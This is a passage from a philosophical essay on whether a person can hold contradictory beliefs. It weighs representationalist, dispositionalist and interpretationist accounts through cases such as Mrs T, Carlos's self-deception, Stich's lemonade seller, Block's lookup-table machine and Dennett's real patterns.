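Later studies have cast doubt on Spinoza's model. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann observe that most of the evidence for it comes from made-up facts, such as claims about twyrins, which nobody has the prior knowledge to reject. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, argue that the early experiments mixed up memory with guessing. They showed 208 people 60 invented advertising claims, most of them with a badge that marked the claim as true or false, and used a statistical model to separate what people remembered from what they guessed. If memory marks only falsehoods, people should remember "false" badges better than "true" ones. When most claims were true, the estimated probability of remembering the badge on a recognised claim was 0.62 for "true" and 0.66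 for "false". When most were false, it was 0.61 for "true" and 0.57 for "false". Neither difference was significant. The experiment tests Spinoza's model of memory but does not repeat Gilbert's procedure, because nobody interrupted the participants.

Other recent work gives Spinoza's view more support. *Processing of veracity cues* again found that people more often mistook false information for true. In the three experiments of *Illusory implications*, people who had incidentally read that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903 gave higher truth ratings to the claim that it continued through the world wars. Familiarity does not explain this well, because other premises lowered people's ratings of new statements. Mere exposure therefore seems to create beliefs, at least sometimes. But a reader ends up with contradictory beliefs only if she also keeps believing what she believed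 before.

### Corrected claims and outgrown theories

People sometimes seem to keep using a claim after learning that it is false. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one corrected it, saying the closet had been empty. Many readers could recall the correction but still blamed the paint or gas when asked, for example, why there had been so much smoke.

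Stored contradictory beliefs explain such a reader's answers well. Like Tom, she retrieves one belief when asked about the closet and the other when asked about the smoke. But she might instead doubt the correction and have only an uncertain opinion about the closet. Or she might accept the correction and still attribute the smoke to the paint because she has no other explanation. Johnson and Seifert found that people relied less on the retracted claim when the correction came with another cause for the fire, which suggests that the need for an explanation is part of the reason they rely on it.

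People's responses to fact-checks also count against the idea that people automatically believe every claim they read. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports an experiment in which some participants read fact-checks of claims that were new to them, and others never saw the claims. When the fact-check confirmed a true claim, average belief in it rose from 4.03 to 5.49, or to 5.11 if readers were doing a distracting task. When it corrected a false claim, undistracted readers believed the claim less than people who had never seen it, and distracted readers believed it about as much as those people did. If distracted readers had automatically accepted the claim and then been too busy to reject it, they should have believed it more than people who had never seen it.

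In 2012 the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 students with years of scientific education to judge, as quickly as possible, whether 200 statements were true. Some statements, such as "the Moon revolves around the Earth", are true according to both science and the intuitions people have held since childhood. For others, such as "the Earth revolves around the Sun", science and intuition give opposite answers. The students were slower and less accurate on the second kind in all ten subjects tested, from astronomy to genetics. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that learning a scientific theory suppresses the earlier, intuitive theory without erasing it.

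The delay is good evidence that something from childhood survives and interferes, but weaker evidence that it is a belief. People are also slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue, and none of them believes the ink is red. To show that a physics student still believes that the Sun circles the Earth, we would want to find her using the idea as a premise, for instance in planning where to put a sundial. A quick wrong answer that she immediately takes back could be just a habit.

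### The case from cognitive science

Besides citing delays, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that psychologists have found many regularities in how people acquire, use and change beliefs. In their view, inner representations explain these regularities, while dispositions merely restate them.

Their simplest example is sorting cards. People are faster and make fewer mistakes when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. A representationalist can say that the two instructions lead to inner sentences with different structures, and that someone who has stored the negative one has to translate SPADE into NOT A DIAMOND AND NOT A HEART before she can match the card to it. A dispositionalist can say that one sorter is disposed to work quickly and the other slowly, but that leaves the difference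 unexplained.

The structure of inner sentences may also explain inference. In another experiment they describe, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and the experimenters then flashed a 3 too briefly to be noticed. This made people respond faster to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not speed up their responses to a 3. If the two numbers had merely become associated, we might expect the effect to run both ways. An unconscious rule for inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p" would work in one direction only.

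Neither result involves contradictory beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum address those through dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In a 1959 experiment, participants turned knobs and then agreed to tell the next person that the task had been fun. Those paid $1 for lying later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20. According to dissonance theory, the $1 group believed both that they were decent people and that they had lied for no good reason. They escaped the discomfort by coming to think that they had not really lied.

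Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum apply the theory to Schwitzgebel's example of a mother who denies that her son smokes marijuana but feels dread when he comes home late with red eyes, and who harshly criticizes a friend whose child smokes it. They say that she believes both that her son smokes and that he doesn't, that any mention of teenage smokers activates both beliefs, and that she relieves the resulting discomfort by condemning her friend. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is busy at work and thinking about something else, and they answer that she still believes both.

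This is a possible explanation, but the mother is fictional, and a suspicion she would rather not examine might make her as uncomfortable as a belief would. The evidence for dissonance theory has also weakened. In 2024 a team led by David Vaidis reported a replication in 39 laboratories, in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. The theory predicts that students who felt free to refuse would change their opinions more than those who had little choice, but they did not. Even if the theory is right, it implies that conflicting beliefs tend not to last once they come to mind together, so most lasting contradictions would be between beliefs that rarely do.

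### Mrs T and the meaning of a stored sentence

So far we have assumed that a stored sentence keeps its meaning whatever else the person believes. The philosopher Stephen Stich questions this in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, using the somewhat idealised case of Mrs T, a woman he knew as a child. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 deeply shocked her, and she often talked about it. In old age she gradually lost her memory, though her reasoning stayed sharp. A few weeks before her death she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she did not know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was.

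Nearly everyone Stich asked said that Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. But the theory he is criticising implies that she still did. On that theory, a mental sentence token counts as the belief that McKinley was assassinated because of how it would interact with other beliefs if the person had them. Mrs T's token kept its causal powers when she lost her other memories. If somebody restored those memories, the token would lead her straight to the conclusion that McKinley was dead.

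Stich concludes that the content we ascribe to a belief depends on the network of beliefs around it. If so, there is a limit to how inconsistent someone can be. Tom can have contradictory beliefs about Tuesday because he otherwise thinks about meetings and days of the week as we do. Suppose that he also both believed and disbelieved that Tuesday comes after Monday, that meetings involve more than one person, and everything else he might say about them. He would have many related beliefs where Mrs T had none, but we would have no better reason than in her case to think that his inner sentence was about a meeting on Tuesday. The patient with Cotard's delusion who said that he was dead may be a partial example. If he accepts hardly any of the usual consequences of being dead, it is unclear what he believes about himself.

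Nobody can say exactly how much two people's related beliefs can differ before they no longer share a particular belief. Stich imagines future scientists whose beliefs about hydrogen differ radically from ours, and who say that the airship Hindenburg exploded because it was full of hydrogen. When he asks people whether the scientists share our belief about the Hindenburg, they tend to answer "yes and no". This answer is awkward for a theory on which a given sentence is either in someone's belief box or not.

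Fodor himself denied that content depends on other beliefs. He thought an inner symbol is about death because of its causal connections with deaths in the world. On this view, Mrs T could still have her belief, and inconsistency, however great, would not change what Tom's sentences mean. But accepting it means disagreeing with nearly everyone about Mrs T. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would probably accept that disagreement, because they expect everyday judgements about belief to fail in many cases and look to science to correct them. Stich, too, doubts that intuitions alone can defeat a theory.

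Another answer is that Mrs T remembers the English words but has lost the thought, as someone might recite a line of a song in a language she does not speak. This agrees with most people's judgement. But we then have to say how much a person must know about death to have thoughts about it, so the content of a belief depends on other beliefs after all.

### How many beliefs are in the box?

Schwitzgebel objects that the representationalist picture raises questions not worth asking. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), he describes Cynthia, who believes there is beer in her fridge. She also seems to believe there are fewer than 100 bottles, there is cheap beer in the kitchen, there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, and so on. If such beliefs can vary in nine respects, such as brand, price and location, with ten possibilities for each, there are 10⁹ of them.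 Even if she stored only one per cent, she would have ten million sentences about her beer.

Representationalists usually reply that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs and holds the rest tacitly, meaning she could quickly derive them. Schwitzgebel objects that this definition counts too much as belief. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is divisible by 3. Anyone who knows this rule could quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, but most people do not believe it until they add the digits. Contradictory beliefs make the problem worse, because anything can be derived from a contradiction in a few steps. Tom would therefore tacitly believe everything, including that the Moon is made of cheese.

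To avoid this, the representationalist can count as tacit beliefs only what Tom would actually infer, given which sentences he retrieves together and how he reasons. Tom would never infer anything about the Moon from his diary. This repair is sensible, but it makes tacit beliefs depend on how a person is disposed to reason. So if most of our beliefs are tacit, dispositionalism is right about most of them.

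This still leaves open which beliefs Cynthia stores. She might store THERE IS BEER IN THE FRIDGE and work out the rest, or she might start from THERE IS LUCKY LAGER IN THE FRIDGE. Schwitzgebel (2023) raises the same question about action in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, because on Fodor's account some particular sentence must have caused her to go to the kitchen. He calls the attempt to count stored beliefs a "pseudopuzzle" in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*.

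Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that an experiment could answer such questions. Retrieving a stored sentence should generally take less time than inferring a new one, so someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should be quicker to agree that there are eight than that there are fewer than 127. They admit that timing is an imperfect guide, since it can take longer to recall an old password than to work out something new. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate these effects from the time it takes to understand the words. He may be right about Cynthia's beer, but the objection does not apply equally to every stored belief. We have little reason to care which of two nearly equivalent sentences she stores, but whether Tom still has both of his affects what he will do when he next opens his diary.

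Another criticism concerns the claim that beliefs are inner causes. The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry has argued that there is little evidence that ordinary people think of them this way. He suggests that when we explain someone's action by citing a belief, we may be placing the action in a larger pattern in the person's life rather than naming an event that produced it. If Curry is right, representationalists cannot claim that their theory spells out what we all mean by "belief".

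They can reply that the theory is about what beliefs are, not about what people take them to be. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a disposition causes nothing by itself. Cynthia gets up because something happens in her mind, just as a glass breaks because something strikes it. Kozak, in *Why Should We Be Realists About Beliefs?*, adds that people sometimes give up a belief because they see it conflicts with another. He argues that if the rules of logic can influence us in this way, beliefs must be real causes that we can tell apart.

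These arguments make it likely that inner states of some kind cause what Tom and Cynthia do. Schwitzgebel can accept that, and even that some of these states are representations, because he denies only that they must match, one for one, the beliefs we ascribe. In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he says he would give up dispositionalism if scientists could point to one structure in the mind and show that having it is what it takes to believe that your daughter is at school.

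## Beliefs as the assignments of a rational interpreter

Interpretationists hold that a person's beliefs are the set that makes the best sense of everything he says and does. They therefore do not need to know whether Tom, the man whose diary and colleague disagree about a meeting, has one sentence stored in his head or two. Making sense of people means finding reasons for what they do, so an interpreter has to assume that Tom is at least roughly rational before she can ascribe any beliefs to him. This makes ascribing contradictory beliefs to him harder to justify.

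### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do. From the physical stance, we trace every electrical signal through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, we find out how its programmers designed it and assume it is working properly. From the intentional stance, we ignore the circuits and the program, ask what a good player would do in its position, and predict that move.

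Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay that first appeared in 1981, quotes Dennett's rough rules for using the intentional stance. They amount to this procedure:

1. Assume that the system is rational.
2. Ascribe to it the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, its needs and its history.
3. Ascribe to it the desires it ought to have. An animal ought to want food, safety and whatever helps it to get them.
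4. Predict that it will do what is rational for something with those beliefs and desires.

For example, a pigeon that clearly sees a cat approaching ought to believe that the cat is coming, and it ought to want to survive. From this we can predict, without knowing anything about pigeon brains, that it will fly away.

Every step depends on the system being rational, and Dennett at first had ideal rationality in mind. An ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never has contradictory ones. If we ascribe both of Tom's beliefs to him, the last step fails, because we cannot work out what it is rational for him to do about a Tuesday lunch if he believes both that he has a meeting then and that he does not.

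Dennett called himself an instrumentalist about the beliefs we ascribe in this way. He imagined a woman, Mary, and a robot, Sally, that acts as Mary does but runs on a quite different program. Any belief that helps us predict Mary helps us equally to predict Sally, so ascribing it to both does not imply that they share an inner state.

The procedure also works on a thermostat, which we could say believes that the room is cold and wants it to be warmer. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes to exclude thermostats by allowing talk of beliefs only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A pigeon may escape a cat by flying off, hiding or keeping still, responses that have little in common except their purpose, whereas a thermostat just closes a switch.

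### Radical interpretation

Donald Davidson asked how anyone could understand a speaker of an unknown language without a dictionary or a translator, a task he called radical interpretation. If we knew what a man meant by "Es regnet", we could work out what he believes when he says it, or the reverse, but at the start we know neither. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, a collection of his essays, compares this to having more unknowns than equations.

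His solution is to assume that the speaker is much like us, with beliefs that are mostly true and consistent by our lights. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. An interpreter who knew no German could use it as follows:

1. She notes when the man accepts a sentence as true. He accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and rejects it when it is dry.
2. She assumes that he is usually right about the weather, and concludes that the sentence probably means that it is raining.
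3. She notices that he rejects "Es regnet nicht" whenever he accepts "Es regnet", and the other way round. She concludes that "nicht" means "not".
4. One day he says "Es regnet" when a garden sprinkler is wetting his window. She keeps her translation and ascribes a mistake to him.

Without charity, she could equally suppose that "Es regnet" means that the sun is shining and that he is always wrong about whether it is. The third step shows why contradictions would undermine her interpretation. If he often accepted "Es regnet" and "Es regnet nicht" together, she would lose her reason for thinking that "nicht" means "not", and therefore for thinking that he had contradicted himself.

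Davidson thinks interpretation requires charity because a belief has its content only through its connections with other beliefs. On his view, we cannot say that someone thinks a piece of ice is melting unless he has many true beliefs about ice, water and cold. Stich drew a similar conclusion from the case of Mrs T, who could still say that McKinley was assassinated but no longer knew what dying was.

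### Lewis's constraints and rival interpretations

David Lewis turned radical interpretation into a question about what fixes a person's beliefs, as opposed to how we discover them. In a 1974 essay he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked what would make one assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings to him the right one. His main constraints were these:

- Karl should have the beliefs and desires that he ought to have, given the life he has led. Lewis called this charity too, but it allows for errors that we would have made in Karl's place. If everyone has lied to Karl about his parents, the best assignment gives him false beliefs about them.
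- His beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
- His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- The meanings of his sentences should depend in a simple and regular way on their parts, and should fit a general practice of trying to speak truthfully.

No assignment to a real person will satisfy all of these perfectly, so the right one is the one that does best overall. A contradictory pair counts against an assignment but need not rule it out. If we ascribe to Tom only the belief that the meeting is on Tuesday, he has no good reason to accept his colleague's invitation to lunch. If we ascribe only the opposite belief, he has no good reason to decline his friend's. He learned nothing new in the hour between the calls, so we have little reason to say he changed his mind. Ascribing both beliefs makes him less consistent but gives him a reason for each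 answer, so it may be the best assignment.

Lewis was a realist because he thought beliefs are inner states with the causal role that the constraints on interpretation describe. Those constraints do not require a separate inner sentence for each belief.

Philosophers disagree about what follows if two assignments of belief fit a person equally well. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, describes a priest and a deacon who agree about everything a parishioner says, feels and does. She attends mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but she also says that she isn't sure about Easter. The priest concludes that she believes in the resurrection, and the deacon that she does not. According to Curry, Dennett would say that if both men predict her equally well in the long run, there is no further fact about what she believes. Davidson would say that one of them is wrong, because equally good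 interpretations can differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius readings of the same temperature do. Lewis hoped that if two assignments ever fitted perfectly, this would show that we had overlooked a constraint. Curry thinks that the priest and the deacon may both be right, each relative to his own way of modelling belief.

Even if Curry is correct, the parishioner does not have contradictory beliefs on that account. Neither man ascribes both beliefs to her, and only an interpretation that contains both would make her inconsistent.

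### Davidson on contradiction and self-deception

Davidson thinks that a person can believe p and also believe not-p, but can never believe "p and not-p" while recognizing that it has this form. His example is a man who believes that he is bald and also believes that he is not bald. Davidson rejects the premise of exclusion, that whoever believes not-p does not believe p, because it would imply that the man does not believe he is bald. He also rejects agglomeration, which would imply that the man believes he is both bald and not bald.

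Donald Davidson rules out belief in a conjunction of the form "p and not p" because he thinks nothing a person could say or do would be good enough grounds for ascribing it. If a man says that he is bald and not bald, we do better to suppose he means that his hair is thin. This explanation is convincing for the bald man but less convincing for Graham Priest, who carefully argues that the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", is both true and not true.

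But why does Davidson allow the separate beliefs? He wants to explain how people can be irrational by their own standards, and his fullest example is Carlos, who is about to take a driving test:

1. Carlos has failed twice, and his instructor has been discouraging. He believes that he will probably fail again.
2. This thought is painful, so he has a motive for believing that he will pass.
3. He dwells on his charm and on the fact that he knows the examiner, and he pushes his past failures to the back of his mind.
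4. He comes to believe that he will pass. He is still aware that the evidence points to failure, and that awareness is what keeps him looking for reassurance.

Carlos's wish to avoid pain gives him a reason to want to believe that he will pass, but it is not evidence that he will. The wish causes the belief without being a reason for it. Davidson observes that this is ordinary between two people. If you grow a beautiful flower because you want your neighbour to come into your garden, she may come because she wants to see the flower. Your desire caused hers but was not her reason for coming. He concludes that one mind can be irrational in Carlos's way only if it has parts, and something in one part can cause a belief or desire in another without being a reason for it.

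Davidson places a boundary between the parts of the mind. Carlos normally accepts whatever his total evidence best supports, but the boundary keeps him from applying this principle to his belief that he will pass. In the extreme case, where the belief that he will fail directly causes the belief that he won't, the boundary also keeps the two beliefs apart. The parts overlap a great deal, since both beliefs depend on what Carlos knows about cars and examiners. If he considered everything at once, the boundary would disappear and he would lose one of the beliefs.

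Davidson admits that this is in tension with the principle of charity, because the more parts we allow in a mind, the more inconsistency we can tolerate. He answers that it is a matter of degree. We can understand Carlos's lapse because he is sensible about nearly everything else.

Davidson calls such boundaries "conceptual aids" and says that we do not discover them by introspection. He places one wherever two beliefs obviously conflict, so the boundary describes the division in Carlos's beliefs, but citing it to explain why he never brings them together would be circular. Later work on divided belief attempts to specify independently which beliefs guide a person on which occasions.

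Philosophers also dispute whether self-deception requires contradictory beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, even those who think that people deceive themselves intentionally disagree about this. Some of them separate the deceiver from the deceived in time. Davidson mentions that a man could avoid an unpleasant meeting a year away by writing the wrong date in his diary and relying on his bad memory. When he misses the meeting, he has only one belief about its date. Davidson does not count this as a pure case of self-deception, because the intention that produced the man's false belief does not sustain it and what he did need not be irrational.

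*Against The Deflationary Account of Self-Deception* examines theories that avoid ascribing contradictory beliefs. The best known is Alfred Mele's, on which Carlos's wish to pass biases how he weighs the evidence, so that he ends up believing only that he will pass. Davidson could ask why Carlos would then keep avoiding his instructor, but a suspicion that he might fail would explain this. Davidson thinks that people are seldom certain of both p and not-p, and that a self-deceiver is more often just inclined to believe each. His account shows that we can describe a self-deceiver as having contradictory beliefs without contradicting ourselves, but not that many self-deceivers have them.

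### When rationality fails

Davidson ascribes contradictory beliefs to a person and posits a boundary in the mind between them. Dennett at first thought that the practice of ascribing beliefs fails when someone contradicts himself. We can insist that the person is rational and so cannot mean what he says, or we can take his word for it and ascribe an irrational set of beliefs. Dennett thought neither position was stable, and that there is "no coherent intentional description of such an impasse".

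Ben read in an email that the bridge was closed but drove toward it the next morning. From the intentional stance, we predict that he will take another road. When he does not, we check whether he read the email and whether he had some reason to visit the river. If he did read it and had no such reason, we move to the design stance and say that he drove there out of habit. On Dennett's early view, there need not be a fact about whether Ben believed at that moment that the bridge was open.

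He considered relaxing the theory to allow believers a certain number of mistakes. He compared this to adding a rule to chess that a game is legal if it contains no more than a fixed number of illegal moves. The comparison is apt if rationality defines belief as the rules define chess, but less apt if rationality is only a good guide to what people will do, since we can improve a guide by adding exceptions.

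### The lemonade seller

In Stich's counterexample, a neighbour's boy at a lemonade stand charges him 12 cents, takes a quarter and returns 11 cents instead of 13. We could explain the boy's mistake in several ways, each of which predicts something different about what he will do next.

| What we ascribe to the boy | Asked "How much change is this?" | Asked "What is 25 minus 12?" | Given a quarter for two glasses |
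|---|---|---|---|
| He believes that a quarter is worth 23 cents | "11" | "13" | asks for another cent |
| He wants to cheat | "13", which is a lie | "13" | keeps the cent if he can |
| He has learned that 25 − 12 = 11 | "11" | "11" | returns 1 cent |
| He thinks he picked up 13 cents | "13", until he looks | "13" | returns 1 cent |
| He made a slip in subtracting | "11" | "13", after some thought | returns 1 cent |

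Stich says he would first assume that the boy is not yet good at sums. He would not suppose that the boy has an odd belief about quarters or wants to steal 2 cents. Most people would agree, and if they pointed out the mistake, they would expect the boy to look surprised, do the sum again and hand over the 2 cents.

If the boy made a slip, he has inconsistent beliefs. He believes that the lemonade costs 12 cents, that a quarter is worth 25 and that the right change is 11. If he also remembers from school that 25 − 12 = 13, he has all the information he needs to see his mistake. An ideally rational system could not be in this state, though it is ordinary for a child.

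Dennett correctly replies that we are still relying on the boy's rationality. We expect him to be embarrassed and to pay up because we assume that he wants to be honest and will see his error when someone shows it to him. Dennett also argues that predictions of lapses do not properly belong to the intentional stance. He allows that we might say of a chess player, "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen", but thinks that if we had rigorous support for such a prediction, we would restate it in terms of the player's design.

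Being bad at sums is a fact about ability, and may be best explained from the design stance. But because of his slip, the boy believes 11 cents is the right change, and we need to ascribe that belief to predict that he will calmly say "11" when a customer asks. So the intentional stance is more useful if it allows for mistakes.

Dennett's remaining claim is that there may be no fact about exactly what the boy believed. According to Stich's review of one of Dennett's books, Dennett considers it a philosopher's myth that every belief has a single, precise content. There often seems to be a fact, because a few questions would separate the five explanations in the table. But the questions may also change what the boy believes. If he grabbed a dime and a penny without thinking of a number, and first considered the sum when the customer asked, his answer does not reveal what he believed before.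 A representationalist will say that a sentence about 11 cents either did or did not play a part in his choice of coins. An instrumentalist will say that once we have predicted everything the boy does, there is nothing left to find out about what he believed.

### Similarity to ourselves

Stich proposes that we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves, not with an ideal. On his theory, "Tom believes that the meeting is on Tuesday" means roughly that Tom is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely, "The meeting is on Tuesday." How similar the states must be depends on the purposes of the conversation. We are used to making slips in arithmetic, so we have no trouble ascribing them to the boy.

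Two factory workers illustrate the difference between this theory and Dennett's. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to halt an operation that led to an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that every engineer recognises as a danger sign, but the proof required a theorem that nobody discovered until six months later. An ideally rational system would have believed the equation, but nobody would expect Oscar to. Otto's job was to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. He says he had memorised this instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but never thought to evacuate the building. We suspect him of lying, because we cannot imagine making that mistake ourselves.

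Stich adds that Dennett's ideal would make nonsense of psychologists' research on reasoning. In one well-known task, participants see four cards showing, for instance, E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, since an odd number with a vowel behind it would break the rule, but most people miss the 7. Stich notes that people do much better when the rule concerns something realistic. To describe such results, a psychologist must be able to say that people understand the rule and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

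Dennett also suggested that natural selection would make creatures nearly rational, because it favours true beliefs. Stich replied that it favours useful beliefs. For example, an animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to avoid every similar berry, although most are harmless.

Stich's theory has its own difficulty with systems that reason better than we do. A weak chess player who wants to predict a strong computer should look for the best move, as Dennett recommends, rather than ask what move she would make. Similarity explains why we find the boy's mistake easier to understand than Otto's, but it cannot be our only basis for predicting what others will do. Stich's objection survives only in its claim that familiar inconsistencies, such as Tom's double-booked Tuesday, do not make belief ascriptions incoherent.

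### Minimal rationality

Christopher Cherniak argued in the 1980s that ideal rationality is the wrong requirement for any creature with a finite brain. Checking whether 138 logically independent beliefs are consistent by going through every combination of true and false would involve 2¹³⁸ combinations, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak calculated that a computer could not finish in 20 billion years, even if it checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton.

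He concluded that a believer need only be minimally rational. She must do some of the things that her beliefs and desires make appropriate, draw some of the obvious conclusions, and sometimes remove inconsistencies. Tom passes this test easily. A man who accepted every sentence along with its negation and never corrected anything would fail it, and we would have no idea what he believed.

Cherniak never says how much "some" is, but that may be right, since there seems to be no exact point at which a confused person stops having beliefs. His argument defeats the claim that believers must be ideally rational. It hardly affects Davidson's view, because Davidson says that there is no definite list of basic principles of rationality and that nobody can settle in advance which departures from them we will be able to understand.

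### Whether instrumentalism presupposes real attitudes

In *Instrumental Intentionality* (1988), Lynne Rudder Baker argues that Dennett's official instrumentalist theory conflicts with the way he uses its key concepts. She concludes that instrumentalism does not avoid the choice between saying that beliefs are scientifically respectable and saying that all belief ascriptions are false.

Wright (2002), in *What Could Antirealism about Ordinary Psychology Possibly Be?*, argues against the instrumentalist view that we ascribe beliefs to a person, Joan, only because it is useful to take a certain stance toward her. Wright objects that "taking the intentional stance is entering into an intentional state", since someone who takes it has expectations about Joan and a purpose in forming them. If those attitudes are real, at least some attitudes are more than useful descriptions. If they too are only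 useful descriptions, someone else must find them useful, and the same problem arises for that person's attitudes. Wright also finds it bizarre to suppose that a person ascribes beliefs to herself merely so that her own behaviour will surprise her less.

An interpretationist can answer that Joan's beliefs do not depend on anyone actually interpreting her. A lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody puts it in water, and Joan could likewise be predictable from the intentional stance even if nobody took it. This answer stops the regress, but it appeals to a fact about Joan that holds whether or not anyone describes her, which is what realists wanted. Baker's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that ascriptions are nothing but tools, but not against the claim that having a belief is being interpretable in a certain way. Dennett moved toward the latter claim in his later paper "Real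 Patterns".

### Block's machine

Being interpretable may still not be enough for having beliefs. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a table:

1. Programmers list every remark that a person could type to begin a conversation, and store one sensible reply to each.
2. For each of those exchanges, they list every remark that could come next and store a sensible reply to it, and so on for an hour of conversation.
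3. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the entry that matches the whole conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

In conversation, the machine is as easy to interpret as an intelligent person. It will give reasons for saying the bridge is safe and answer objections. But it only matches strings of letters, and Block thought any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. If he is right, two things can behave alike even though only one has beliefs.

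One reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. If people could type any of 1,000 remarks at each turn, a 20-turn conversation would require about 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, stored replies. This is a good reason to think that anything that talks sensibly for an hour is not looking up its replies in a table. But it does not refute Block's argument, which is about what intelligence is and so requires only that the machine be conceivable.

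Davidson gives a better reply when he discusses Alan Turing's proposal that a computer thinks if a questioner cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. He objects that typed answers do not show whether the computer means anything. To find that out, an interpreter has to see what objects and events cause its remarks, and the computer must have a history of dealing with people and things. Block's machine does not meet this standard, because its remarks about rain have no connection with rain.

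However, we can imagine putting the table into a robot and adding an entry for every possible sequence of images from its cameras. The robot would now say "It's raining" when it rained, and after a few years it would have a history as well. Most people would still hesitate to say that it had beliefs. They would also hesitate over Dennett's own example, in which some apparent people turn out to be puppets that Martians control remotely. He conceded that this would upset our view of them as believers, although, as Stich points out, they would be as predictable as before.

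Interpretationists can exclude the robot by adding a condition on how it produces its behaviour. They might require that the same stored information can guide many different actions, so that changing one piece of information alters all the actions it guides. Under this condition, discoveries about someone's internal workings could show that she has no beliefs, although the condition does not require an inner sentence for each belief.

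The condition also affects when we should ascribe contradictory beliefs. Suppose the robot calls the bridge safe in one conversation and unsafe in another. From its behaviour alone, an interpreter might ascribe two beliefs to it with a boundary between them, as Davidson does with Carlos. But if Carlos stopped believing that he would fail, he would sleep better, stop avoiding his instructor and no longer need reassurance. If an engineer corrected the entry that makes the robot call the bridge unsafe, only that reply would change.

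## Positions between realism and instrumentalism

People can often tell what others believe from their words and conduct, without examining the mechanisms inside their heads. Several philosophers infer that beliefs are real enough to make such ascriptions true, although they need not be separate items in the head. These philosophers disagree about how real beliefs are, and about whether one person can hold two that conflict.

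### Patterns in noisy data

Dennett started out as an instrumentalist, but in "Real Patterns" (1991) he called himself a mild realist. He proposed that beliefs are patterns in what people do, and that a pattern is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it, if some description of the data is shorter than the data themselves. The description can contain mistakes, as long as the description and a list of its mistakes are together still shorter than the data.

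His main example is a set of pictures, each with ten rows of 90 dots. A program fills every row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which produces five black squares separated by white ones. The program then changes some of the dots at random. The squares are obvious if it changes one dot in a hundred, but if it changes half of them, the picture looks like television static.

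We could record any of these pictures dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or state the rule ("ten black, ten white, and so on") and list the exceptions. The rule needs only a few dozen bits, but the list gets longer as the noise increases. The table gives the shortest average length that information theory allows for the list.

| Dots that break the rule | Bits needed to list them | Bits needed without the rule |
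|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 900 |
| 10% | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 730 | 900 |
| 33% | 823 | 900 |
| 50% | 900 | 900 |

The rule still saves a little space when a third of the dots are wrong, so by Dennett's test the bar code is still there, but the rule saves no space when half of them are wrong.

Patterns also let us predict things with less computation. Dennett discusses the Game of Life, in which a simple rule determines which squares of a grid are "on" at each moment. Certain groups of five squares, called gliders, regain their shape every four moments, one square further along the diagonal. To find out where a glider will be after 400 moments on a grid of 40,000 squares, we could apply the rule to every square at each moment, which takes 16 million steps. Or we could predict that it will have moved 100 squares diagonally, which is correct unless it hits something. A glider consists only of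 squares, but someone who never noticed gliders would be missing something about the grid. Dennett thinks that someone who knew all about our neurons but had never heard of beliefs would similarly be missing something about us.

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who find different patterns in the same data and use them to bet on what will come next. Suppose their rules agree about 720 of 900 dots and are right about all of these. Each dot is either black or white, so one of the two men must be right about each of the other 180. Suppose Jones is right about 90 of them and Brown about the other 90. Each man's rule then has 90 exceptions, but not the same 90. If the rules are equally short, so are the full descriptions of the data. Either man could bet on more dots from the same source at even odds and gain about $8 for every ten $1 bets. Jones will dismiss as noise some of the dots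 that Brown considers part of the pattern, and nothing in the dots shows that he is wrong.

Dennett thought that two interpreters could disagree about a man's beliefs yet predict his behavior equally well, with each explaining away different lapses. He therefore held that there need be no further fact about which interpreter is right.

We can apply the test to Joan, who calls the bridge safe but drives the long way round. Suppose we record 100 occasions when her words or actions bear on whether the bridge is safe. On 60 she talks as if she thinks it is, and on the other 40 she takes the detour. If we ascribe to her only the belief that the bridge is safe, we need about 97 bits to list the 40 exceptions, compared with 100 bits to record every occasion directly. Ascribing only the opposite belief does no better. But if we ascribe both beliefs, adding that one guides what she says and the other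 how she drives, and this leaves five exceptions, we need only about 29 bits to list them, plus a somewhat longer rule. The contradictory pair is then a real pattern, although neither belief alone is.

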